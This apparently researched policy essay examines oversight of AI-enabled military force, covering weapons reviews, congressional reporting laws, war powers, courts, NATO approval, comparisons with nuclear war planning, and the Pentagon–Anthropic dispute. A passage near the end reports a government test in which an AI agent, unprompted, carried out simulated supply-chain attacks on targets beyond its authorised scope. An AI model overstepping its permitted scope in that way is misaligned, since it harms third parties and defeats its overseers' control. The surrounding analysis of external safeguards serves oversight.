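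Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether forces can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. With an autonomous weapon, the answers depend much more on the plan for using it than they do with a rifle, because the weapon's ability to tell military from civilian targets varies with its surroundings. A drone might reliably tell minelayers from tankers in open water but fail among fishing boats with similar hulls. A lawyer can approve the drone for open water only, but that condition protects people only if the staff who set the drone's patrol areas know about it.

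Article 36 lets each state decide how to review weapons and does not require it to publish its reviews. It is also hard to apply to software that keeps changing. If engineers retrain a recognition model every few weeks, a full legal review each time would be impractical, but a single review at adoption would soon be out of date. A workable compromise is to repeat fixed tests after every update and send the model back to the lawyers when the results fall outside agreed limits. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare" under the article.

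### British policy

In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre conduct Article 36 reviews. The ministry has publicly explained the procedure but does not publish individual reviews. Its main policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a set of internal rules published in November 2024, requires organisations within the ministry to appoint senior officers for responsible AI and assess ethical risks throughout a system's life.

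British ministers have said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but the government has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon system. Under the American approach, a programme manager can use the definition and the exemptions to work out whether three named officials must approve a drone, but this also gives the manager a reason to describe the drone as semi-autonomous. A British manager has less to gain from such a label, because the degree of human involvement is supposed to depend on the circumstances of use. But outsiders have no clear standard for checking the ministers' claim about fully autonomous weapons.

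British policy addresses the questions that a plan raises more directly than the US directive does. It accepts that people may control a weapon by supervising it in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. If a British frigate launched the strait drones with nobody watching each attack, human involvement would consist largely of setting the patrol boxes, the time limit and the recognition score. The officer who chose those settings would need to know how many fishing boats use the strait and have enough authority to refuse a commander who wanted a lower score.

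## Oversight by legislatures, courts and allies

A British officer who refuses to lower a recognition score still answers to superiors in the same ministry, whereas people outside a defence department have different powers. Legislators control money, courts can award damages or order an official to stop, and allies can withhold airfields, troops or consent. Their influence depends largely on when they learn of a plan. They can help shape its design before it is approved, or prevent an attack before it is used. Once people have been harmed, they can only investigate, compensate and try to change the next order.

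### What US law lets Congress see

Congress has a stronger legal right to see execute orders than to see the plans behind them. Section 1744 of the 2020 defence authorisation act lets the chair or senior minority member of either house's armed services or appropriations committee request, in writing, any execute order that the defence secretary or a combatant commander has approved. The secretary must provide the order and a detailed briefing within 30 days. In "extraordinary circumstances" the secretary may limit the committee's review, but must make that decision personally and still send the committee a written explanation and a detailed summary within the 30 days.

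A committee can request only an order it knows about, so the same law requires the secretary to send the committees, every 90 days, a summary of every execute order in force. The summaries would also remind members of permissions that an earlier secretary gave.

Under section 1067 of the 2025 act, the committees no longer have to ask for execute orders. The section requires the secretary to send them any new or revised order within 15 days, according to a letter from Reed and Wicker (2025), the senior Democrat and the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. It applies to orders issued at the direction of the President or the secretary, so an order that a combatant commander issues on his own authority seems to fall outside it, though a committee could still request such an order.

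Neither law covers a contingency plan before it is put into effect, and the Pentagon's limits on who may see such plans exclude most legislators. As a partial substitute, the secretary of defence was previously required to give the defence committees a detailed classified briefing on new planning guidance by 15 February of any year in which such guidance was required. Congress repealed this requirement in August 2018, in the same act that gave the under secretary for policy, a civilian, more authority over plans.

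Nuclear plans have been even harder to see. In 2000 Senator Bob Kerrey asked for details of nuclear targeting and did not get them, although he represented Nebraska, where the nuclear planners work, and had recently been vice chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee. At the time, Congress was also setting a minimum size for the arsenal, through a law Kerrey opposed that barred the Pentagon from cutting strategic weapons below the limits in the START I treaty.

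The President used to report a new nuclear employment strategy to Congress on the day he issued it. Since January 2013 he has had to report it at least 60 days before implementing it, according to notes to the law reprinted by CustomsMobile. That gives Congress enough time to hold a hearing or amend a spending bill. But a description of the strategy would not have told Kerrey how many weapons the planners had assigned to each target.

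### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people. Donald Trump said they were smuggling drugs for a Venezuelan gang. Many more strikes followed, there and in the eastern Pacific. The case tests whether overseers can see the orders behind such strikes, regardless of any role AI may have played.

The public knows little about the orders themselves. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Trump had secretly signed a directive telling the Pentagon to use force against certain drug cartels. The Pentagon would normally have needed at least one execute order to carry it out. If Hegseth issued one by the day of the first strike, the committees should have had a copy by 17 September.

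On 23 September Reed and Wicker asked Hegseth for every execute order behind the military's operations against the cartels. Under the 30-day rule, he had until 23 October to provide them. Reed and Wicker also told him that the department had not sent the required quarterly list, so they had nothing to check his answer against.

On 6 October they sent a second letter, asking for any written Justice Department opinion on whether the strikes were legal. They also asked for a complete list of the groups that the President had determined the United States was in an armed conflict with and could use lethal force against. Such a list works like declaring a force hostile. When the Senate Armed Services Committee published both letters, it said none of these documents had arrived.

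Even full compliance with the 15-day deadline might have come too late for the first 11 people, because a secretary can sign an order on Monday, have forces attack on Tuesday and still meet the deadline. The deadline mattered more for the later strikes, because they continued for months and Congress could have tried to change their terms.

### Withholding the secretary's travel money

Before the strikes began, the committee had drafted a version of the 2026 defence authorisation act that would have withheld a quarter of all funds for the Office of the Secretary of Defense until the department produced the quarterly list. The final act withheld only a quarter of the office's travel budget. According to press accounts, the conditions for releasing that money included providing the missing execute orders and unedited video of the strikes.

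The bill passed the House by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. But in the White House's *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, he said he would read duties to notify Congress in advance as applying only where notice was "feasible and consistent with the President's constitutional authorities". He also objected to two sections that withheld money until officials made particular changes.

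A penalty of this size is slow to take effect. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2025, so an office that spent its travel money evenly would not have reached the 75 per cent limit until the end of June 2026. Hegseth could therefore have ignored the conditions for six months after the act became law without having to cancel any travel.

Congress obtained some of what it wanted. In December 2025 the Pentagon showed senior members of the relevant committees video of the 2 September attack, including a second strike that killed survivors. Public sources do not establish which execute orders the department handed over, or when, but the committee's next draft suggests it was still dissatisfied in June 2026.

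That draft, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), is the Senate version of the 2027 act. Section 354 withholds 75 per cent of the travel money, allowing the office to spend "not more than 25 percent" until Hegseth meets seven conditions. Some press accounts say the draft withholds 25 per cent, an understandable mistake because the 2026 act withheld that share.

The first condition is compliance with the 15-day law on execute orders. Others require unedited video of strikes on designated terrorist organisations in Southern Command's area, and the unredacted civilian-harm investigations into three strikes in Yemen and the strike on the school at Minab. The committee also wants an investigation that the head of Special Operations Command ordered on 20 January 2026, but the bill does not state its subject. The remaining conditions concern notice of sensitive military activities, an intelligence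 requirement and a report on support for Ukraine. Until Hegseth complies, the Pentagon's comptroller would have to report every 30 days how much travel money the office had spent, so that Congress could check whether it was keeping to the limit.

An office spending evenly would reach the 25 per cent limit after three months instead of nine. If Congress passed the bill after December 2026, the office might already have reached the limit and have to stop spending at once.

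The bill was not yet law in early December. The House had narrowly passed its version in July, while Democrats had blocked the Senate version in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*. At a conference in California in December, Hegseth was still urging Congress to approve his budget, and Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* describes continuing disputes over the authorisation bill.

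The War on the Rocks article argues that Congress cannot legally force a defiant executive to meet its requirements, and has to rely on appropriations, oversight and even impeachment. This may be a little too pessimistic about the reporting laws. An officer who knows that Congress will read an order has a reason to draft it carefully, and officials who miss a clear deadline have to explain themselves to members of their own party. But the boat strikes support the article's main point. A Republican chairman and the senior Democrat agreed on what the law required, and still had to ask for documents they should have received automatically.

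Legislators also have reasons to hesitate. Withholding a larger sum could delay work that most of them support, and a member who demands to see an order shares responsibility for what it permits. Secrecy need not stop them from asking, because Reed and Wicker had named the cleared staff who would read the orders.

### Reports on autonomous weapons

Congress has set separate reporting requirements for autonomous weapons. Section 251 of the 2024 defence authorisation act requires the secretary of defence to notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain it. If the Pentagon met the President's September 2026 deadline for updating the directive, the committees should have been notified by early October, even if the notification was not made public.

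Committees receive this notice after the new policy has taken effect. They can still respond before the Pentagon approves many weapons under it, because weapons take years to develop. They would have less time if a change exempted an existing weapon from senior review, because a command might be able to use that weapon the same week.

Section 1066 of the 2025 act added a requirement for periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. These reports could show Congress whether officials were approving every weapon they reviewed or sending some back. They are less useful for stopping a particular weapon, which may enter service long before the next report. They also cover only the weapons themselves, so a report could list the strait drones without mentioning the six-hour limit or the recognition score that a command had chosen for them.

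The 2026 act has a subtitle on AI and relevant provisions in other titles. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes only selected provisions, so it leaves unclear whether any part of the act extends these duties.

The reporting laws would fit standing plans better if they covered a weapon's settings as well as the weapon itself. Congress could ask for notice when a command changes a weapon from operator approval to automatic fire, or goes beyond the traffic and time limits that the tests support. It would not want notice of every adjustment to a recognition score.

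### War powers when permission comes first

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them. Unless Congress authorises the operation, he must end it within 60 days of the date he submits the report or the date it is due, whichever is earlier. He can take up to 30 more days if he needs them to withdraw forces safely.

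Approving a plan does not trigger any of this, because the time limits start when forces are used. A President could approve the strait plan, grant the commander authority to start the drone phase and load the firing criteria without having to report to Congress under the resolution. The report would be due after the commander had used that authority.

The deadlines in the execute-order laws run from a different date, so these laws are more useful when force is authorised early. The table compares two cases. In the first, the secretary issues the order for the strait and the drones attack two days later. In the second, he issues a standing order a year before any crisis. The table shows when Congress would be told under each rule if the department complied and a committee requested a briefing the day after receiving the order.

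| Event | Order issued two days before the first attack | Standing order issued a year before the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the order is due | 13 days after the attack | 350 days before |
| Requested briefing is due | 44 days after | 319 days before |
| War powers report is due | 2 days after | 2 days after |
| Unauthorised hostilities must end | 62 days after | 62 days after |

In the second case, the committees would have most of a year to question the order, refuse to fund it or amend the law. Advance permission therefore need not reduce oversight, but it does when the department withholds the order, or when Congress receives it in peacetime and nobody reads it closely.

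Remotely operated weapons create another difficulty, because the resolution does not define "hostilities". Trump reported the first boat strike on 4 September 2025, so the 60 days ended on 3 November. The Washington Post reported that shortly before then, a senior Justice Department lawyer told legislators that the limit did not apply. The strikes came largely from drones launched from ships too far away for the people on the boats to endanger US personnel. The Obama administration had also cited the low risk to US forces when it continued operations over Libya beyond 60 days in 2011.

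On this reading, the choice of equipment can decide whether the limit applies. If only armed drones attacked the minelayers, and the coastal state could not strike back at the drones' crews, the President might claim unlimited time. If a destroyer joined the attack within range of the coastal state's missiles, the 60 days would start. Congress would therefore have least power to stop the use of the weapons that most reduce the danger to US forces. Supporters of the interpretation can reply that the resolution was a response to Vietnam, meant to keep Americans out of long wars. But its text refers to hostilities, not casualties, and a drone campaign can still provoke an attack on US bases.

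Congress can vote to end an operation, but the President can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both houses. The Senate rejected resolutions on the boat strikes and Venezuela in autumn 2025, and a later attempt to challenge Trump's war powers over Iran also failed.

Legislators can also create long-lasting permissions. In October 2002 Congress authorised force against the threat from Saddam Hussein's Iraq. US forces removed Saddam in 2003, yet the Trump administration cited the authorisation in January 2020 when it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Congress repealed the authorisation only in the 2026 defence act. This case nearly meets the test of entrenchment, because the permission outlasted its original reason. But officials from both parties had offered new reasons for keeping it, including the fight against Islamic State, and the repeal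 passed easily once leaders included it in a bill that had to pass.

### Why US courts rarely intervene

A person who wants a US court to block a plan has to show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. Almost nobody can do this with a secret plan for an event that may never occur. For example, a fisherman working in a strait covered by such a plan does not know that its patrol boxes exist. Even if he found out and sued, a judge would probably rule that his fear was speculative. Courts also treat many military decisions as political questions, which the Constitution leaves to the President and Congress.

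A court may decline to review a planned killing even when the target has been publicly named. In 2010 the press reported that the US government had authorised the killing of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American cleric in Yemen. His father asked a federal court in Washington to stop it. The judge dismissed the case that December, ruling that the father lacked standing to sue for his son and that the central issues were political questions. A US drone killed al-Aulaqi in September 2011.

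Relatives of two Yemeni men killed by a drone in 2012 also sued and lost. In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), a federal appeals court held that judges could not second-guess the decision to strike. Janice Rogers Brown wrote the court's opinion, but in a separate opinion she called congressional oversight a joke and asked who would check this power if judges would not. Her criticism identifies a real gap, because courts often defer to the political branches on the assumption that Congress will supervise the executive.

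The case most relevant to automated weapons arose from the downing of Iran Air 655. Relatives of some passengers sued the government and several companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), another appeals court rejected the idea that every wartime claim is a political question. It still dismissed the case because Congress had kept the government's immunity for combat activities, and the court extended similar protection to the companies. If the strait drones sank a family's fishing boat by mistake, the family could face the same barrier, even with proof that engineers had been careless in choosing the recognition score.

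The families received money through a separate case that Iran had brought against the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled it in 1996, almost eight years after the attack, for $61.8 million in compensation for the Iranian victims. The settlement did not require the Navy to change its rules of engagement.

Judges have good reasons to be cautious. They cannot easily assess an imminent missile attack, and a public trial could reveal how a plan works. These concerns are weaker when a case is about whether officials sent Congress a document by a statutory deadline. Even then, courts have often refused to let individual members of Congress sue, partly because Congress has remedies of its own. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled that legislators lacked standing to use the War Powers Resolution to challenge the bombing of Yugoslavia.

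German courts have gone further. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the constitution requires the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to approve armed deployments abroad, normally in advance. The government did not ask for approval in 2003, when German crew members served on NATO radar aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war. The court ruled in 2008 that it should have, because there were concrete signs that the aircraft might be drawn into the fighting.

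The judgment came five years after the flights, but it clarified the rule for later governments. A Bundestag mandate usually sets the task, the area, the maximum number of troops and an end date, often a year away, so the government must give its reasons again if it wants to continue. Members can accept or reject a mandate but cannot amend it, and they do not approve each weapon's engagement criteria.

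### NATO approval and national restrictions

Allies can sometimes intervene before a plan is final. NATO's military headquarters draft the alliance's plans, national military representatives advise on them, and the North Atlantic Council approves the main ones by consensus, so any member can hold one up by refusing to agree. This gives a small country more formal power over a NATO plan than most members of Congress have over an American one.

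Members sometimes use that power for reasons other than improving the plan. In 2019 Turkey held up a plan to defend Poland and the Baltic states because it wanted its allies to treat a Kurdish militia in Syria as a terrorist threat. It relented the following year. In 2023 Turkey delayed new regional defence plans over how they named certain places, before NATO leaders approved them at a summit in Vilnius. Turkey objected early enough to affect the plans, but not over whether the forces were adequate or the assumptions sound.

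After approving a plan, the North Atlantic Council normally takes a separate decision to start an operation. It can delegate that decision in advance, as it did over Kosovo. On 13 October 1998 the Council issued activation orders for air strikes on Yugoslavia. On 30 January 1999 it authorised NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, to order strikes if diplomacy failed, and the bombing began on 24 March. This predelegation was fairly open, because all the member governments knew that Solana had the authority and had almost eight weeks to argue for withdrawing it.

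Governments also keep control through caveats, which restrict what their own forces may do under NATO command. In Afghanistan, for example, Germany kept most of its troops in the relatively quiet north and limited their use elsewhere. Commanders complained that such rules made it hard to move forces where they needed them, and other allies thought they were bearing more of the danger. But without the restrictions, some governments could not have won support at home for sending troops.

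Allies can also refuse to help with a purely American plan. In 1986 France and Spain denied US bombers permission to fly over their territory on the way to Libya, so aircraft based in Britain had to take a much longer route. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats because it did not want to be complicit in strikes it considered illegal. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, disputed the report. Such a refusal can come before an attack, but it may only make the attack harder. The United States still bombed Libya, and it continued to strike boats.

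Caveats could apply to autonomous weapons as easily as to troops. Suppose an ally supplied ten of the forty drones in the strait and required an operator to approve every shot. If the coastal state jammed communications, those ten could not fire, while a US commander might switch the other thirty to automatic mode. The plan would need to assign the ten drones to patrol boxes where their inability to fire would not leave a gap, so the ally would have to disclose the restriction before the planners drew the boxes. The ally should also ask whether its drones would pass targets to the others, because they could then help to cause an automatic attack that its operators had never approved.

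## How plans for AI-enabled force differ from nuclear war plans

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) was a plan for an enormous nuclear attack that a President could order, and nobody ever carried it out. Armed forces use AI-enabled systems every day, under permissions from many officers and with software that private companies keep changing. The lessons reviewers learned from the nuclear plan therefore apply only partly to the strait plan. Franklin Miller's staff, for example, went through the nuclear targets and asked why each needed so many weapons, which they could not have done with a plan that lets a drone choose the targets.

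### Who gives the order

In the United States, the President alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs can advise him, but he does not need their agreement, and nobody has the authority to overrule him, even if he chooses badly. Except where the President had delegated this authority in advance, a reviewer of the SIOP knew that the plan had to serve his decision, and could ask whether it would give him the options he had requested.

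Many people share authority over AI-enabled force, and some of them may never speak to one another. Suppose the defence secretary approves attacks on minelayers in the strait. The combatant commander then extends the drones' time limit from six hours to twelve, and the drone unit lowers the recognition score required for an attack so that fewer minelayers escape. If the lower score doubles the error rate, these two modest changes will together quadruple the number of mistaken attacks per mission, without anyone having approved that increase.

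A register could help policy staff see the combined effect of permissions for automatic fire. Each command would list every permission in force, with its time limit, its settings and the officer responsible. But in a war, officers will change settings faster than they update the register, so entries will be out of date. Software could record the changes automatically, though somebody would still have to read thousands of entries and notice which ones together have a new effect.

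### Feedback and habit

The United States last used nuclear weapons in war in 1945, 15 years before the first SIOP. Planners had only exercises and calculations to learn from, so no failed mission drew attention to the 17 weapons aimed at one Arctic base. Weapons in regular use provide much better evidence. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and within two years the Defense Science Board had publicly explained what was wrong with the system.

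Regular use also makes people less watchful. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven system together with Claude, a language model, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that, according to the Pentagon's own figures, reliance on Maven surged over the same period. Suppose an operator receives 50 recommendations a day and one in 500 is wrong. The operator then sees a wrong one about every ten days, after hundreds of correct ones have each given them a reason to accept the next.

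The feedback can be wrong. If analysts record everyone killed in a strike as a fighter, the system's error rate will look like zero whatever it really is. Reviewers learn from mistakes only when someone investigates them thoroughly, and the military was slow to do that after the strike on the school at Minab.

Airports deal with habit by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners see. A command could likewise insert false targets among the recommendations and count how many the operators reject. The software would have to prevent operators from firing at a planted target, and operators might learn to recognise the fakes. The method also measures only the kinds of error that testers think to plant.

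### A list of targets or a rule for finding them

The SIOP matched weapons to listed targets, so a person with the right clearances could pick any target and ask why it was there. The strait plan contains patrol boxes, profiles of boats and a minimum score. Nobody can tell from these which vessels the drones will attack, because that depends on which vessels turn up and how the model classifies their images. Lavender was in between, since it reportedly produced a list of names, but the length of the list depended on a chosen score.

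The recognition score therefore needs the scrutiny that damage criteria rarely received. A defence secretary who approves "minelayers" as targets has not chosen a score, just as Eisenhower did not choose between 70 and 99 per cent when he approved the aim of prevailing.

Engineers could turn the rule back into something like a list by running the drones' software on recorded traffic from the strait and giving reviewers the vessels it would have attacked, along with those it only just rejected. Reviewers could then examine individual cases, as Miller's staff did. If they checked 300 randomly chosen entries and found no civilian vessel, they could be about 95 per cent confident that civilians made up less than 1 per cent of the list, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. On a list as long as Lavender's reported 37,000 names, 1 per cent would still be 370 people. To be equally confident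 that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 entries without finding a civilian vessel.

But recordings describe past traffic. Once war starts, fishermen may stay in port and minelayers may disguise themselves as fishing boats. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Peacetime data may likewise be unsuitable for testing a system meant for wartime use in the same place.

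### How fast the contents change

Planners revised the SIOP almost every year, and a nuclear warhead design can stay in service for decades, but a supplier may update an AI model every few weeks. An annual review therefore suits nuclear plans better than plans that rely on AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a command reviews the strait plan once a year, the supplier updates the recognition model every fortnight, and each update independently has a 5 per cent chance of altering which targets the drones select. The chance that at least one of the 26 updates between reviews alters target selection is then about 74 per cent.

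If the updates are independent, the chance that none of the 26 alters the drones' targeting is 0.95 to the power of 26, or about 26 per cent. The chance that at least one does before the next review is therefore about 74 per cent. The table shows how this figure changes with the interval between reviews and the assumed chance per update.

| Time between reviews | Updates in that time | If 1% of updates alter targeting | If 5% do | If 10% do |
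|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2 | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| 12 weeks | 6 | 6% | 26% | 47% |
| 26 weeks | 13 | 12% | 49% | 75% |
| 52 weeks | 26 | 23% | 74% | 94% |

Nobody has published the true percentage for a military system, but there is some evidence that commercial models can change a great deal between major versions. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes experiments in which a US evaluation firm asked language models to mark targets in drone and satellite images. The share of satellite responses with a marked target rose from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 92 per cent for Opus 5.5, released ten months later. Over the same period, the figure for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

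These were new generations of a product, not fortnightly updates, so they cannot provide the 5 per cent figure. Vals AI measured whether the models would do the task, but did not specifically evaluate their accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real US military workflows. Still, the results suggest that an approval based on one version may be a poor guide to the next.

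A system's use can also change while its code stays the same. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, give the example of Maven, originally a tool for analysing video that operators later adapted for targeting. They argue that a new function should trigger a new legal review.

### Re-approval, expiry dates, logs and independent analysts

A plan could require new approval after every material change, but someone would have to decide which changes are material. A fixed test after each update, like the one suggested for legal reviews, could settle this, for instance by comparing the old and new versions' decisions on 10,000 recorded vessels. If the test caught 80 per cent of the updates that alter targeting, the 5 per cent chance in the example would fall to 1 per cent, and the annual chance would fall from 74 to 23 per cent. To bring the annual chance below 10 per cent,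 the test would need to catch about 92 per cent of those updates. A supplier that sees the test often enough may also tune its model to pass, perhaps unintentionally.

An expiry date works even if nobody notices a change. On the same assumptions, a 12-week limit leaves a 26 per cent chance that an unreviewed change occurs before the permission lapses. But a permission that lapses during a battle could leave a crew without its defences, so commanders will press for automatic extensions. They would have less reason to do so if, after the permission expired, the drones could still fire with an operator's approval instead of being grounded. Jamming could still cut the operator off, and the drones would then not fire at all. A commander may reasonably accept that risk when the drones are attacking minelayers, but not when they are defending a ship.

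Nuclear planners had no record of how their plan performed, whereas an AI-enabled system can store one each time it is used. A useful log would hold the sensor data, the model version, the score, the operator's answer and the operator's response time. According to MeriTalk, a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. It also requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. This is a partial step towards such a log, because the instruction covers how developers write software and does not ensure that a command can later identify which version of a model picked out a particular boat.

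A log can record that an operator pressed "accept" after four seconds, but not what the operator was thinking. If a drone is lost at sea, any records it hasn't sent are lost too. The command that holds the remaining records has some stake in who reads them.

The nuclear record most strongly supports using independent analysts with full access, like Miller's staff. For the strait plan, full access would mean giving analysts the text and its annexes, the drones' settings, the logs, and a copy of the model to run themselves. Few people can both run such a model and judge a naval operation, and analysts who depend on the command for their next job may soften what they write. Analysts also need some power to make the command respond. George Kistiakowsky had excellent access in 1960, but the planners replied in detail only after the first SIOP had taken effect. Requiring the command to answer in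 writing before the plan's next renewal would address that delay, though it would not oblige anyone to accept the criticism.

### What testers can try out

Nobody can test a nuclear war plan, though physicists can test a warhead and the Air Force regularly launches missiles without one. The United States has tested a long-range missile with a live warhead only once, when the Navy fired a Polaris over the Pacific in May 1962, and it stopped regular nuclear explosive tests in 1992. Reviewers of the SIOP, the US nuclear war plan, had to argue about calculations, such as how much of a city would burn, that no acceptable experiment could settle.

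Engineers can test the strait drones against old hulks towed across a range, and the command can fly them unarmed over real shipping. It is unclear whether anyone does enough of this. Developers of language models set most of their own safety standards, and Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) notes that their tests of whether a model is ready for sale do not cover international law or military decision support. Human Rights Watch argues that adoption has outpaced testing so much that the battlefield has become the testing ground. It accepts that developers should improve systems step by step, but objects to trying them out on real people.

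The White House memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, called for standard testing methods within 120 days, or by early October 2026. Standard methods would make it harder for each supplier to choose tests that favour its own product. The memorandum also called for officials to plan an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

The best way to test the strait plan would be to have unarmed drones patrol the strait for weeks and record which vessels they would have attacked, while people on nearby ships checked the results. At the 2,000 civilian tracks a day assumed earlier, 15 days would provide 30,000 tracks. If the drones made no mistakes, testers could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000.

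That would still be far above the rate of about 1 in 1.2 million needed for 30 days of automatic fire. Demonstrating the lower rate would take about 3.6 million tracks, or almost five years of patrols, during which a supplier that updates the system every fortnight would change it nearly 130 times. So a command can test an AI-enabled system far more thoroughly than a nuclear plan and still not establish that it is safe enough, because the system changes before the test is finished. Peacetime patrols would also provide little evidence of how the system would perform once an enemy starts hiding. Assaad and Dorsey similarly think that simulations cannot fully reproduce the conditions of battle.

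### Locks, keys and software limits

Many nuclear weapons have permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. Kennedy ordered them for US weapons in Europe in June 1962. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and the two officers of a missile crew must turn keys that are too far apart for one person to turn alone. These safeguards are easier to review than a targeting policy because an inspector can examine a lock or watch a drill.

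Locks protect against unauthorised use but not against a bad plan. The SIOP was excessive even when every lock worked. Locks also depend on how people use them. Bruce Blair, an analyst and former missile launch officer, said the Air Force had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, but the Air Force denied it.

Some limits on AI-enabled systems are enforced by separate software, such as a program that blocks firing outside a patrol box. Others are instructions that a model has learned to follow, and these are much less dependable. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working as an agent with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked to, the agent completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other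 people install) against targets outside its authorised scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. All of this took place in simulation, according to The Next Web's article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

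Neither model was a weapon, and a recognition model that only classifies pictures of boats cannot break into a computer. The results are more relevant to agents that carry out a chain of tasks, like those the Pentagon announced in June 2026 for work that could extend from planning to strikes. In the British test, the newer model exceeded its scope more often than the older one, so a command should not assume that a more capable agent will follow its orders more closely.

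The lesson for the strait drones is to put the limits outside the model. A separate device could disconnect the firing circuit when a drone leaves its patrol box or passes its six-hour limit, whatever the model recommends, and switching to automatic fire could require two officers to agree. An enemy who falsifies satellite navigation signals could still mislead the device about where the drone is, and the second officer may agree out of habit. The device can also enforce only limits on place and time. It cannot tell a minelayer from a fishing boat, which is the decision most likely to go wrong.

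### Suppliers and the dispute with Anthropic

Private companies build nuclear missiles and submarines, but after delivery the manufacturer has no say in where the President aims them. The supplier of a commercial AI model trains it, may keep updating it and sets terms for its use. In 2026 this led to an open dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models.

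Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic make Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The talks collapsed, and in March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The label, normally associated with foreign adversaries, bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

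Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he accepts that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports him saying that the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas" and that current AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The government responds that the armed forces need full access to any model they build into sensitive systems. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

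NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the two barred purposes. If so, the two sides were arguing mainly about who may set the limits. In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a wider disagreement. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms of service also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He may have meant the rules Anthropic announced on 8 October, which NDTV says bar customers from using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software.

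Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair process. Her *anthropic v dow summary judgment order* (2026) notes that the department kept seeking a contract immediately afterwards, telling the company "we are very close here". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing authorised tasks, and that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson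 dissented, arguing that the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

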